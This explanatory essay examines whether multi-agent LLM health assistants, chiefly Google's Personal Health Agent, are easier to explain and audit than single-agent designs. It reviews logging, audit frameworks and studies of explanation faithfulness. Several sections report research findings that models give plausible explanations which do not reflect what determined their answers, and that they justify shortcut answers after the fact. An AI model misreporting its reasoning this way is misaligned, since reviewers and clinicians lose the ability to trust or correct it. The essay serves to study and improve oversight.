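# Multi-agent design and the explainability and auditability of LLM health assistants

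## The claim and the terms it depends on

An LLM health assistant is a program that answers people's questions about their health in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model (LLM), software that developers train on huge amounts of text so that it can write replies. Many assistants can now also read a user's own data. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, and users in the United States can connect their medical records and Apple Health data so that the model can, for example, compare a new laboratory result with earlier ones. Google's competing coach, available worldwide since May 2026, uses sleep and fitness measurements, nutrition, local weather and any medical records that users share.

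When an LLM health assistant gives bad advice, someone may have to work out why, such as the developer or a clinician whose patient followed the advice. Some developers argue that this is easier if the assistant consists of several specialised parts instead of one model that does everything. Whether they are right depends on what the parts are and on what they mean by "explainable", "traceable" and "auditable", which people often use interchangeably.

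### One question, two designs

People who wear fitness trackers often ask, "How can I get better sleep?", which takes more work to answer than it seems to. *Transforming Wearable Data into Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents* (Merrill, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2024) lists the steps. An assistant has to check that recent data exist, choose what to improve (duration, regularity, disturbances), calculate averages, look for unusual nights over a month or so, and compare the results with population norms and the person's general health before recommending anything.

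Merrill and colleagues built a single agent to do all of this, the Personal Health Insights Agent (PHIA). An agent is a language model that has a role, instructions and often tools, and that serves as one part of a larger system. PHIA runs in a loop of three stages. In the "thought" stage the model writes a plan. In the "act" stage it calls a tool, either to run Python code that analyses the user's table of sleep data or to search the web. In the "observe" stage the system adds the tool's result to the text the model is working from. The loop repeats until the model has an answer. For the sleep question, the model might calculate the month's average, search for the recommended number of hours and then write its advice. PHIA is a single-agent assistant because one model with one set of instructions carries out every step, however many times the loop runs. Some authors call this design "monolithic".

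A multi-agent assistant divides its work among several agents. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Personal Health Agent, which has three specialist agents, one each for data science, health knowledge and coaching. A coordinator (called an "orchestrator" in many papers) selects which agents act, sets their tasks and combines their outputs. When a user asks how to improve their sleep based on last week's data, the coordinator puts the coaching agent in charge and has the data science agent analyse the sleep records first, but the user sees only one reply. *How we are building the personal health coach* (Patel and Thng, 2025) describes Google's similarly structured consumer coach, in which a conversational agent directs a data science agent and a domain expert, for example in fitness.

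Both designs can write code and look things up, but the multi-agent assistant adds named parts, each with its own instructions, and messages that pass between them. The dispute is over whether these parts and messages help or hinder a person who later has to reconstruct what happened.

### What a reviewer might want to know

"Transparency", the usual word for the quality at stake, is too broad to test. In the study *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), builders of multi-agent systems meant different things by it. Some wanted a picture of how the agents communicate, like software engineers' diagrams of relationships and dependencies. Another had in mind metrics, fact-checkers and bias-detection tools to check the output. A system could satisfy one of these people and be useless to another, so testing the claim requires narrower terms.

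A *trace* is the recorded sequence of inputs, outputs and tool calls behind an answer, including which component carried out each step. The health check-up assistant in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) has a central tracing layer that logs the provider, model, calling agent, delay and number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) for every model call. It logs searches and other tool events under the same ID as the model calls from that turn of the conversation. These fields identify which agent acted, but a reviewer also needs the text each agent received and wrote to learn what passed between them.

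*Traceability* is whether someone can follow an output back to the components and data that produced it. *Provenance* is the record of where a single claim came from and how it was passed on. If the coach writes that a user averaged 6.2 hours of sleep, the provenance of that figure runs from the watch, through a particular piece of code, to the coach's message.

*Explainability* is how well a person can understand why the system gave an answer, and a good trace does not guarantee it. In a mild example from Merrill and colleagues, twelve annotators with little Python experience had to judge PHIA's reasoning, much of which was Python code. Two experts therefore set up a pipeline in which another language model translated the code into English, so the annotators relied on that model's account of what PHIA had done.

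Knowing Python would help only up to a point, because even a complete log can leave an answer unexplained. Suppose a reviewer has the complete log of a sleep conversation and can follow every calculation in it. The model then writes "stop exercising after 8 p.m." when it could equally have written "keep a fixed bedtime". The log records that the advice followed those inputs, but not why the model produced that advice instead of the other, which depends on the model's internal computation.

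An explanation can also be easy to understand but false. Suppose the assistant says it gave its advice because the user slept badly after late workouts. If the model would have given anybody the same advice, that explanation is false. *Faithfulness* is whether a stated reason reflects what determined the output. One way to check it is to remove something and see whether the answer changes. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes how Afolabi and colleagues did this with medical questions by redacting reasoning steps one at a time and counting a step as causal only if removing it changed the model's prediction. The survey also cites an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues steered models' answers with biasing features that the models' explanations never mentioned.

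A correct answer does not show that a model reasoned soundly either. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compares a model that answers correctly for the wrong reason to a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student may do well in multiple-choice exams but will get the diagnosis wrong when it depends on a subtle finding in the heart tracing.

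### Audit and accountability

The remaining terms concern rules and responsibility. For Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, *accountability* is the goal: someone can determine whether a system kept to its rules and assign responsibility if it did not. *Auditability* is the property that makes this possible, namely that the system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for a reviewer to reconstruct its behaviour. Auditing is the work of doing so. They write the result of a sound audit as

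V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action under review, c the context in which it happened, ν the verdict on whether it complied with a stated policy, r the responsible component or chain of components, and σ the guarantee that nobody has tampered with the record. If any of the five is missing, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy.

Their examples show how a log can omit what a reviewer needs. It may record that an agent called a database but not the query or the data that came back. Or Agent A delegates a task to Agent B and the log holds only B's call, so the reviewer can see what carried out the action but not what started it. Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on information that none of the relevant records contains, compliance is undecidable, no matter how many events the system logged. For example, a health assistant may be required to check a user's medication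 list before it suggests a supplement. If the log never records which data the agent read, nobody can tell from the log whether the assistant followed the rule.

The policies here are rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires the user's approval". An assistant could meet all five conditions for such rules and still give advice whose reasons are obscure, so auditability in this sense does not guarantee explainability. *Failure attribution*, the task of identifying which component and which step caused a failed run, is more specific still, since a run can fail without breaking any rule.

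"Audit" also means something different in a hospital from what it means in a software company. A *clinical audit* reviews care against explicit criteria to improve it. For an assistant, one criterion might be that it tells every user who reports chest pain to seek urgent help. An *incident review* investigates the causes of a single event that harmed or nearly harmed a patient. A *technical audit* examines the software and its records to establish what the system did and whether it followed its rules. A log of agents, delays and token counts may be useful for a technical audit but almost useless for a clinical one.

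### The claim and the case against it

Heydari and colleagues make the claim while explaining why they chose a multi-agent design. They appeal to the theory of modular cognition, on which the mind consists of specialised subsystems, and to human expert teams, whose members achieve more together than any of them could alone. They argue that the modular approach gives more complete answers and also enhances explainability, because "tracing outputs back to the specific function of each agent" makes the system's decisions "more transparent and interpretable", which they call essential in sensitive health contexts. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the version that *Nature* published in October 2026, keeps the passage almost word for word, but none of its 11 benchmark tasks tests the claim about explainability. The analogy with teams gives a reason to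 expect better answers from specialists working together, but it is weaker support for explainability, because a team can reach a good decision and leave a poor record of how it got there.

Wiratunga, Wijayasekara and colleagues make a stronger claim in *iCARE*, a framework for health dialogue systems presented at a 2026 workshop: "modular, specialist agents keep decision logic interpretable and auditable". One of their examples shows the appeal of this idea. When a user asks whether to go for a run this afternoon, the system combines the outputs of a biomarker agent, a risk agent and an exercise agent, and then an ethics agent checks the result. If the advice turns out to be dangerous, an auditor can inspect the risk agent. But the paper assumes the claim and doesn't test it, because its experiment measures how often questions reach the right agent.

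A third group of proponents does offer a measurement. *A Multi-Agent Audit Framework for High-Stakes Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in mental health screening, a multi-agent workflow beat single-agent prompting in 91.4 per cent of pairwise comparisons on "interpretability quality", and attributes the gain to explicit task decomposition. This result bears on explainability but doesn't establish faithfulness, because an explanation can be easy to interpret without reflecting how the answer was produced.

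Critics start from the messages between agents. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews literature that describes "compound opacity", in which several partly opaque agents that exchange information can be harder to understand than one, even when each is interpretable on its own. On this view, someone can know each agent's function and still not know what the agents communicated to each other. Speaking from the builder's side, a participant in *So There's a Catch-22 Here* similarly said that the interactions between agents are "really important to figure out why something happened".

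Another objection is that several agents may be unnecessary. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) presents a medical system in which a single model instance forms hypotheses, tests them and acts under rules that a machine can check at each step. Its developers call this design cheap and auditable, and criticize multi-agent medical systems for reaching conclusions through dialogue rather than a checkable procedure. Heydari and colleagues come close to making the same argument in the *Nature* paper when they credit the working cycle of one specialist, the health knowledge agent, with a "transparent and auditable reasoning trace". That cycle alternates reasoning with tool use, much as PHIA's does. If the cycle makes the agent auditable, a single-agent assistant that uses it can be auditable too.

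### Four links

The claim is comparative, so a fair test would compare a multi-agent assistant with a single-agent one that has equally careful logs. The claim also moves too quickly from traceability to explainability, since knowing which part of the system produced a text is not the same as knowing why. The argument needs four things to be true, and each depends on the ones above it.

1. The agents are separate components. If three "agents" are one model under three sets of instructions, reading much the same text, then the name of an agent tells a reviewer which instructions were in force and perhaps little more.

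2. The author and the inputs of each output are known. The reviewer can see which agent wrote a given text, and what it had to work from: the user's data, the coordinator's request, other agents' messages, anything stored from earlier conversations.

3. The final answer can be followed back to those outputs. If the reply warns against late workouts and no specialist agent wrote anything of the kind, the warning entered when the system merged the outputs, and the specialists' records will not account for it.

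4. A human reviewer can use this to find and correct faults. The reviewer has limited time and may be a clinician with no training in software. It is not enough that the answer lies somewhere in the log. The reviewer has to find the faulty part, and someone has to be able to change that part and see the fault go away.

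## How Google's Personal Health Agent produces an answer

Google's Personal Health Agent is a good system for testing the claim because Heydari and colleagues published most of its prompts, the instructions that developers give a model. The prompts show what each component receives and what it must pass on. Heydari and colleagues present the system as a research prototype, not a product. They describe a memory for the assistant's own use but no log for reviewers, so the prompts show only which records a developer could keep.

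Their sleep question, "How can I improve my sleep based on last week's data?", shows how the parts work together.

### From the question to the reply

The coordinator, which runs on Google's Gemini model, first works out what the user needs. The researchers had sorted health queries from Google Search, Gemini and Fitbit users into four groups: general health knowledge, insights from personal data, wellness advice and symptoms. The sleep question is a request for wellness advice. The coordinator then consults a list that pairs types of question with teams of agents. In that list, the health coach is the main agent for advice based on the user's own data and the data science agent supports it, so the coach takes charge of the sleep question.

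The coordinator returns its decision in three fields: the main agent, the supporting agents and a description of how they should work together. A developer who stored these fields would know which agents the coordinator chose for each answer, but not why, because the prompt forbids explanations and has no field for the type of question the coordinator matched. A reviewer could often guess the type from the description of the teamwork. But the list of question types also has an entry for users who want to "identify areas for improvement", which adds the domain expert to the team, and the stored fields would not show why the domain expert had no part in the sleep answer.

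If a question fits nothing on the list, the coordinator leaves the agent fields empty and the system falls back on plain Gemini, so no specialist agent contributes to the answer.

Next, the coordinator rewrites the question for each agent. It might send the data science agent the query "What were the user's average sleep duration and bedtime over the past seven days?" Stored sub-queries would be very useful to a reviewer because they would clearly show what the coordinator left out. If it requested only sleep duration, for example, the coach might never receive data showing that the user went to bed at a different time every night.

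The data science agent first writes an analysis plan in ordinary language. The developers require the plan to define every vague word in terms of specific columns of the user's data, state the dates, include a check that there are enough data, and be precise enough that another analyst would get the same number. The agent then turns the plan into Python code and runs it. If the code crashes, the agent tries again using the error message. A developer could store the plan, each version of the code, the errors and the result. The plan is most useful to reviewers who can't read code, especially because the developers forbid comments in the code. But it only records what the agent intended to calculate, and the code may calculate something else.

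The health coach then drafts a reply. One of its modules handles the conversation, another judges whether it is time to give advice, and a third judges whether the conversation has ended. Before the coach recommends anything, it is supposed to know why the user wants to reach the goal, what reaching it would mean to them, what constraints they have and what kinds of action they prefer. A user who asks for sleep advice may get a question back. The module that judges when to give advice has to write down its reasoning before its verdict. Unlike the choice of agents, this decision therefore comes with a stated reason, but nobody tested whether that reason reflects how the module reached its verdict.

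Before sending the reply, the system reviews the draft. Heydari and colleagues describe this "reflection" as a check for coherence, completeness and accuracy, but the prompt they printed is much narrower. Its stated goal is to avoid asking users for information that their data already contain, such as when they go to bed and wake up. The output is "YES" or "NO", and a "YES" comes with further questions for the supporting agents. A "NO" in the log therefore doesn't show that the system checked the facts. Reflection may not reliably catch unnecessary questions either. In the paper's overview diagram, a sample reply to a similar sleep question includes "what time do you usually go to bed and wake up?"

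The paper is also unclear about which component carries out the reflection. In the main text, the main agent (here the coach) does this, but the prompt seems to be written for the coordinator. A developer would have to settle this before using a log to trace a fault at this step to a specific component.

Finally, the user receives one reply, and the coordinator updates a memory that persists between sessions. The memory holds each agent's insights and the user's goals, obstacles and preferences. Later answers may depend on this memory, so a reviewer would need a copy of it from when the system wrote the answer under review. Heydari and colleagues publish no prompt for this step, so it is unclear whether a stored insight records which agent produced it.

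### What the user sees

The user sees almost none of this process. The paper includes a long sample conversation in which a model plays a 54-year-old woman with diabetes who wants to lose weight, walk more and stay out of hospital. Every reply comes from "PHA" in the same friendly voice, without agents' names or links. In its first reply, PHA tells her that she is "averaging about 5463 steps a day right now" but not which period this covers. In another of the paper's examples, the data science agent answers a question about steps on its own and gives the averages for two periods, the statistical test it used and the p-value. The domain expert agent, when it works on its own, ends its replies with a list of sources. In the sample conversation, PHA connects sleep apnoea to diabetes, weight gain and heart disease without citing a source.

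The specialists can therefore produce details that would let a user check an answer, but the combined reply leaves out those details. One reason to omit them is that someone who wants to sleep better may not care which agent counted their steps. But without them, only people with access to the internal records can trace how an answer was produced.

The same conversation suggests how much a reviewer could learn from those records. The woman mentions that she snores and that her husband says she sometimes stops breathing. The assistant explains that this could be obstructive sleep apnoea, calls the condition a major risk factor for cardiovascular disease and asks whether she has ever been checked for it. It recommends seeing a doctor only in its next reply, after she asks whether she should talk to one.

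Suppose a clinician thinks that this recommendation came too late. The coach's published instructions include a line that might explain the delay, "Do not suggest going to a doctor before eliminating all controllable factors". The modular design makes this line easier to find, because each agent has its own instructions and a reviewer who suspects the coach has only a few pages to read. However, a reviewer could also have found the line in a single agent's prompt by searching for "doctor". The transcript does not show whether the coach wrote the reply. Even if it did, the line may have made no difference, or the researchers may have removed it when they later revised the coach. To test whether the line mattered, someone would have to delete it and rerun the conversation several times, since a model's replies vary.

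An agent's name in a log is also less useful to a reviewer when that agent does many jobs. In Google's consumer coach, as Patel and Thng describe it, the conversational agent directs the other agents, works out what the user wants, gathers context and writes the response. Tracing a bad sentence to this agent in a log would not narrow the search for the cause much.

### Testing the specialists one at a time

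Heydari and colleagues also argue that developers can test and improve each agent separately because each has clear responsibilities. They have much better evidence for this than for the claim about explainability, because they tested and improved the agents separately themselves.

The researchers tested the data science agent's plans and code separately. Ten data scientists marked 141 analysis plans against a rubric, and the researchers used these marks to develop an automatic rater, which then scored plans for 99 health questions. The agent's plans averaged 75.6 per cent, against 53.7 per cent for the base model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most of the gap comes from the part of the rubric on whether the plan checks that there are enough data, where the agent scored 66.5 per cent and the base model 5.3 per cent.

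This result is less surprising given the difference between the prompts. The agent's prompt describes the user's data tables and includes an instruction to check for missing data. The base model's prompt has two sentences of instructions and an output format, and doesn't mention the tables or the check. The result is good evidence that detailed instructions help, but not that they have to belong to a separate agent.

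Data scientists wrote 173 unit tests, each checking that the code gives the right result in a particular situation, such as when there are too few nights of data. The agent's code passed 75.5 per cent of the tests at the first attempt, compared with 58.4 per cent for the base model's code. After retries, the agent's code passed 79.0 per cent.

The tests of the domain expert agent are the closest the paper comes to measuring traceability. Seventeen end-users read answers to 50 health questions and followed the links to check whether the statistics came from the cited sources. The agent's answers passed 96.9 per cent of the time and the base model's 38.7 per cent. Five doctors then compared summaries of 30 people's health data and also rated the agent's references more highly (77.6 per cent against 42.7), but they found no significant difference in factual accuracy (72.7 per cent for the agent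 and 75.0 for the base model).

Thirty-one people tested the health coach by talking with both it and a base model instructed only to be a helpful health assistant. The coach did better on most measures but worse at helping users measure their progress (48.7 per cent against 61.3 per cent). Three professional coaches who read the transcripts also preferred the base model on this point. The researchers therefore rewrote the coach's instructions to emphasise progress before adding the coach to the full system.

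This is a benefit for assurance, the work of building justified confidence in a system before people rely on it. The researchers found a weakness, knew which part had it and could change that part without touching the others. If they had tested only the finished assistant, they might have learned that it was poor at tracking progress, but not whether the problem lay in the coach, the data analysis or the coordinator. They say that the new instructions improved the coach, but readers can't tell by how much. The researchers report no repeat of the coach's test after the revision, and when they tested the whole system, they didn't ask specifically about progress tracking. The closest question was a broad one about setting goals.

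The stages of a single agent can be tested separately. One agent produces both the plan and the code, and the researchers could test each separately because the first stage produces a written plan that people can grade. A single-agent assistant could be tested the same way if it had to write such a plan before calculating anything.

Testing a component shows how often it goes wrong, but not why a particular answer is wrong. If a user's sleep average is wrong, the 79.0 per cent pass rate doesn't show whether the error came from the plan, the code or the coordinator's sub-query, so someone has to look at the trace.

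The components may also receive worse inputs in use than they did in testing. To test the code stage, data scientists rewrote highly rated plans by hand as precise specifications, so the results provide little evidence of how that stage handles a vague plan.

A system built from good components can still perform poorly. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a "Best of Breed" system for diagnosing four abdominal conditions, which the researchers built from the top-performing components. It did very well on measures of process and cost, but its diagnostic accuracy was only 67.7 per cent. It followed clinical guidelines efficiently, but the process measures did not assess whether it collected the data its diagnostic agent needed. The system used only basic coordination, so a better coordinator might have avoided the problem. Still, the researchers could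 discover it only by testing the whole system against clinical outcomes.

### Testing the whole system

Heydari and colleagues tested their whole system against two alternatives that ran on the same model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. One was a re-implementation of PHIA, the single agent that Merrill and colleagues built. The other was a parallel multi-agent system with the same three specialists, but it sent every question to all of them at once and merged their answers.

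The researchers chose 50 people from a study of Fitbit users, five for each of ten common health profiles, such as training for a sport or living with diabetes. They worked with primary care doctors to give each person a background story and a goal. Another Gemini model played each person in a conversation with each of the three systems, which produced 150 transcripts. Twenty end-users and five experts, mostly in fitness coaching, read all the transcripts without knowing which system was which, and ranked the three systems for each person.

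| System | End-users who ranked it best | Experts who ranked it best | Model calls per turn | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Health Agent | 48.7% | 80.0% | 6.5 | 205.3 |
| Parallel multi-agent system | 24.8% | 15.6% | 7.0 | 244.4 |
| Single agent (PHIA) | 26.5% | 4.4% | 3.0 | 36.4 |

*End-users' figures are for overall preference and experts' for response quality, as shares of all rankings.*

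The end-users' ratings of the three systems were much closer together than their rankings. For overall quality, they gave the Personal Health Agent 85.1 per cent, the parallel system 82.7 and the single agent 82.3. The experts' ratings differed more (84.8, 70.8 and 65.2 per cent, in the same order), most of all for asking clarifying questions. Asking such questions is a coaching skill, and PHIA's printed prompt, which is mainly about analysing Fitbit data, contains no instructions on coaching.

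The comparison with the parallel system is more informative. That system had the same specialists as the Personal Health Agent, yet end-users liked it no better than the single agent, so dividing the work among specialists was evidently not enough to please them. Heydari and colleagues attribute the Personal Health Agent's advantage to the way it assigns tasks and reflects on its drafts. Much of that advantage may therefore come from the steps between the specialists, where an answer is hardest to trace.

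None of the rating questions measured explainability or traceability. End-users answered 18 questions about each conversation and experts answered 24, covering topics such as satisfaction, use of personal data, accuracy of health information, tone and timing. The closest questions were about whether health knowledge supported the assistant's suggestions, and the description of the top mark mentions a clear rationale. But a rater could give that mark to a convincing rationale that did not reflect how the system produced its answer. The researchers did not ask raters where a figure came from or which agent had contributed what, and raters could not have answered because they saw only the transcripts.

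The researchers also told the raters not to focus on numerical accuracy and to ignore small differences between the systems in values such as sleep duration. This makes sense in a study of conversation quality, but an assistant could therefore miscalculate the user's average sleep and still win the comparison.

Google has evaluated its consumer coach on a much larger scale. Patel and Thng report more than a million human annotations, and Google received feedback from more than 500,000 users during the public preview (Google, 2026). But the five dimensions that Patel and Thng list (safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation) do not include explainability.

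### Costs and compounding errors

The Personal Health Agent takes nearly three and a half minutes to reply, more than five times as long as the single agent. (The paper's limitations section gives the time as 244.4 seconds, but that is the parallel system's figure.) The researchers had raters read finished transcripts so that response times would not affect the ratings, but users who had to wait might have ranked the systems differently.

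Reviewers may also have to read the input and output of each extra call. At the average rates, a ten-turn conversation involves about 65 model calls, compared with 30 for the single agent.

A longer chain also gives an error more chances to spread. Heydari and colleagues acknowledge that in a cooperative system like theirs "one agent's failure can be amplified through cooperation". Suppose the user in the sleep example wore the watch on only three nights last week, and the data science agent reports the average of those nights as the weekly average without noticing the missing data. The coach builds a bedtime plan around that figure. The reflection step finds no unnecessary questions in the draft and approves it. The coordinator then stores the average in memory, and the following week the coach congratulates the user on an improvement that never happened, though every step after the first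 would look normal in the log.

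## Whether specialist agents are separate components and give true reasons

Heydari and colleagues appeal to the theory of modular cognition, citing *The Modularity of Mind*, a 1983 book in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that some parts of the mind work as self-contained modules. Most specialist agents would not count as modules by Fodor's standard.

### What makes something a module

Fodor listed nine features of modules, including speed, automatic operation and a narrow subject matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), a module doesn't need all nine, but "informational encapsulation" is more or less essential. An encapsulated module can use only its inputs and whatever it stores itself, even if the rest of the mind has information that would correct it. The classic example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two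 equal lines look unequal. The lines still look unequal after you measure them, because the visual system can't use the measurement.

Encapsulation would help a reviewer rule out causes of an agent's output. If an agent has no access to the user's medication list, the list can't have affected that agent's output unless another agent passed on information based on it.

But Fodor's theory also gives reasons to doubt that modules make a system explainable. He thought that people have little access to what happens inside a module, so they can report what a sentence means but not the steps by which they understood it. He also applied the theory only to systems such as perception and language, and denied that reasoning and planning are modular. A health coach that weighs a user's goals against their sleep data is doing the kind of reasoning he excluded.

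Later theorists extended modularity to reasoning by loosening the definition. *Modularity in Cognition* defines it mainly by functional specialisation, meaning that each part has its own job. Specialist agents easily meet this standard, but having a job doesn't limit the information an agent can use. *Moderately Massive Modularity* raises this problem for the human mind: many philosophers regard such a limit, called encapsulation, as the core of modularity, and it is unclear how much of it modules that reason could have.

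The Personal Health Agent's specialists have different jobs but are only partly encapsulated. The data science agent and the domain expert can both use the user's wearable data and medical records, and Heydari and colleagues write that the agents' roles "are not independent". The agents also run on Google's Gemini models, so each has whatever medical knowledge Gemini acquired in training. Denying the data science agent access to a medical database would not remove that knowledge.

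### One model playing every part

If all the agents run on the same model, it is reasonable to ask what having several of them adds. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, give a mathematical answer. They describe each agent as

nᵢ = (bᵢ, pᵢ, τᵢ)

where bᵢ is the underlying model, pᵢ the agent's instructions and τᵢ its tools. A workflow consists of the agents and the rules for which one acts next. Xu and colleagues call a workflow "homogeneous" if every agent has the same b. The Personal Health Agent was homogeneous when Heydari and colleagues compared it with other systems, since it ran on Gemini 2.0 Pro.

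Now suppose that one model plays all the parts in turn. At each step it receives the instructions of the agent whose turn it is and the same history that this agent would have seen. Xu and colleagues show that

H_T(single) =ᵈ H_T(multi)

where H_T is the complete transcript after T steps and =ᵈ means "has the same distribution as". In other words, any given transcript is exactly as likely with one model as with separate agents.

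The result holds under three conditions. A tool must do the same thing whenever it gets the same input. The choice of the next agent must depend only on the visible history and the tools' results. And the model must either choose its words by a fixed rule or use the same random draws in both arrangements.

The proof works one step at a time. Both arrangements start with the same question. If their histories match so far, the same rule selects the next agent, and the same model receives the same instructions and text, so each possible output has the same probability. Any tool then returns the same result, so the histories still match at the next step.

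In the sleep example, one copy of Gemini could follow the coordinator's instructions, then the data science agent's, then the coach's. If it were given the text each agent would have seen, its log could contain the same names and messages as the multi-agent log, and a reviewer could not tell the two apart. So when agents share a model, a reviewer can learn just as much from the log of a single model working through the same labelled steps. Either log helps the reviewer because it divides the work into recorded steps.

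The experiments suggest that this division also accounts for much of the improvement. On MBPP, a programming benchmark, GPT-4o mini scored 72.6 per cent when asked directly. A workflow designed by Xu and colleagues' method scored 81.1 per cent with separate agents and 81.4 per cent with one model playing all the agents.

Real assistants may not meet the conditions exactly. For example, a web search can return different pages on different days. More importantly, the single model in the proof is given only what each agent would have seen, whereas the version that Xu and colleagues tested keeps the whole conversation. This usually made little difference to the scores, but one workflow's score fell from 72.1 to 68.4 per cent on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several sources. Even where the scores were similar, the transcripts may not have been. Separate agents can therefore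 behave differently from a single model that remembers everything, but the difference comes from what the developers hide from each agent.

### What separation lets a reviewer infer

Agents that differ only in their names and instructions are the least separate. Developers can also give agents different data, documents, tools or models, and a reviewer can learn something different from each of these.

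| What differs between agents | What a reviewer can infer |
|---|---|
| Names and instructions | Which instructions the model had when it wrote a text |
| Data and messages received | Which information could not have influenced the output directly |
| Knowledge bases | Which documents the agent could have retrieved, though it may have answered from its training |
| Tools and permissions | Which agents could have taken an action, such as opening a medical record |
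| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Which model wrote the text, and whether a flaw known in one model could have affected it |

These inferences are safe only if software enforces the separation. Laboratory results may still affect the coach's advice if the developers merely tell the coach to ignore them, but a reviewer can rule out any direct effect if the software never sends the coach those results.

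Restricted information can still reach an agent through another agent. Suppose only the domain expert agent can read the medication list, and it sends the coach agent the message "Don't recommend melatonin." The coach's advice then depends on a list it cannot read, so a reviewer needs to see the message as well as each agent's permissions.

A single-agent assistant can have some of these barriers too. Its developers could clear its context between steps or let it open medical records only at one stage. But using different weights requires a second model. Xu and colleagues accept that their method can't fully reproduce workflows that mix models, although they found little benefit from mixing in a small trial. A combination of GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 85.5 per cent on DROP, a question-answering test, while the best workflow using Haiku alone scored 87.5 per cent.

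### Do explanations help predict what a model will do?

Keeping specialist agents separate shows what could have influenced an output. A reviewer might read an agent's explanation to find out what actually influenced it, so it matters whether such explanations are true.

The best evidence that models' explanations are faithful comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Suppose a model decides that a patient has heart disease and explains that the patient's age was decisive. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for a similar but younger patient. If the explanation is faithful, the second model should predict more accurately after reading it.

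The researchers measured the improvement as

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

where NSG stands for "normalized simulatability gain" and A is the predictor's accuracy with or without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the explanation has provided 9 of the 30 points still available, an NSG of 30 per cent. Zero means that the explanation did not help, and a negative score means that it made predictions worse.

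Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, including heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence. The cases in each pair differed in at most two features and came from real data, which avoided implausible invented patients. Explanations improved predictions for every model. The NSG ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent, equivalent to a gain of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points in ordinary accuracy.

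Depending on the model, about 5 to 15 per cent of explanations misled all five predictors in the study. The rate was around 7 per cent for the leading models. In the breast cancer task, such errors were 83 per cent more likely when only one of the two patients had received radiation therapy.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG, which the researchers see as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But the other models' explanations still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a sensible account of what any competent model would consider, rather than from a report of what happened inside the model being explained.

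This matters when one agent explains another's work. If the coach tells the user why the data science agent classed their sleep as irregular, the coach may be guessing, as the outside models were. Its guess might be useful, but a reviewer should not treat it as the data science agent's own account.

The results also cover only a narrow kind of task, in which the models gave one of two answers about cases with a short list of features. Mayne and colleagues say that extending the measure to free text, which is what a health coach writes, is still an unsolved problem. They also warn that an average may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. Someone investigating one harmful answer needs to know whether the explanation for that answer was true.

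### Why some researchers doubt the tests

In their position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (July 2026) call models' explanations of themselves "highly plausible, questionably faithful". They argue that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answers, without access to information about that process. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision. Models' output also tends to match what people want to hear, which makes a false explanation more convincing.

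They also criticise tests that alter the input and check whether the answer changes. A model may give different answers to the same question, so a changed answer may be due to chance. It may also be due to something trivial, such as a missing comma. If a tester removes the relevant words, the model may still give the same answer by relying on what it learned in training.

These criticisms only partly apply to Mayne and colleagues' study, which used real cases instead of deleting words. The study also estimated, for two models, how much random variation limits the score. A predictor with perfect knowledge of Qwen3-32B's most likely answers could have reached an NSG of 77.8 per cent, but the explanations achieved only 35.6 per cent, so random variation does not account for most of the shortfall. The small advantage of models' own explanations also counts against the claim that models have no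 access to how they decide. However, Herrewijnen and colleagues' main doubt still applies, because an explanation can help predict an answer without describing the process that produced it.

They advise treating explanations as arguments for people to assess, not as accounts of how the model reached its decision. A clinician could check whether the evidence supports the coach's advice without believing that the coach used it. This would help the clinician decide whether to follow the advice, but would help less with finding out why the system gave it.

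### Tests on medical questions

Two studies from 2026 tested explanations on questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam, and both got worse results than Mayne and colleagues did.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) ran its redaction test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 100 questions. Each model had to list up to five reasoning steps and quote the words in the question that supported each step. Hiding one of these quotes changed the answer only about 10 per cent of the time.

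*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* reports a similar experiment with six models and 150 questions. The models listed the clinical concepts they gave as reasons for their answers, and the researchers removed each concept from the question in turn. The answer changed for 23.3 per cent of the concepts. In one case, the concepts GPT-4o mini listed included a newborn's unusual physical features and heart defect. Removing the heart defect changed its answer, but removing the physical features did not.

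These figures probably understate how often the models used the reasons they gave, because the test removes only one step at a time. Suppose a patient has crushing chest pain, sweating and an abnormal heart tracing. A doctor might use all three to diagnose a heart attack but still make the same diagnosis if any one of them were missing, so by this test none of the three would count as a cause. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives only a lower bound.

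The same problem may explain an odd result in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, where the cited concepts mattered less often when the answer was correct (21.2 per cent) than when it was wrong (39.8 per cent). Easy questions may contain more clues than a model needs. The researchers instead suspect that models use shortcuts on easy questions and justify the answers afterwards.

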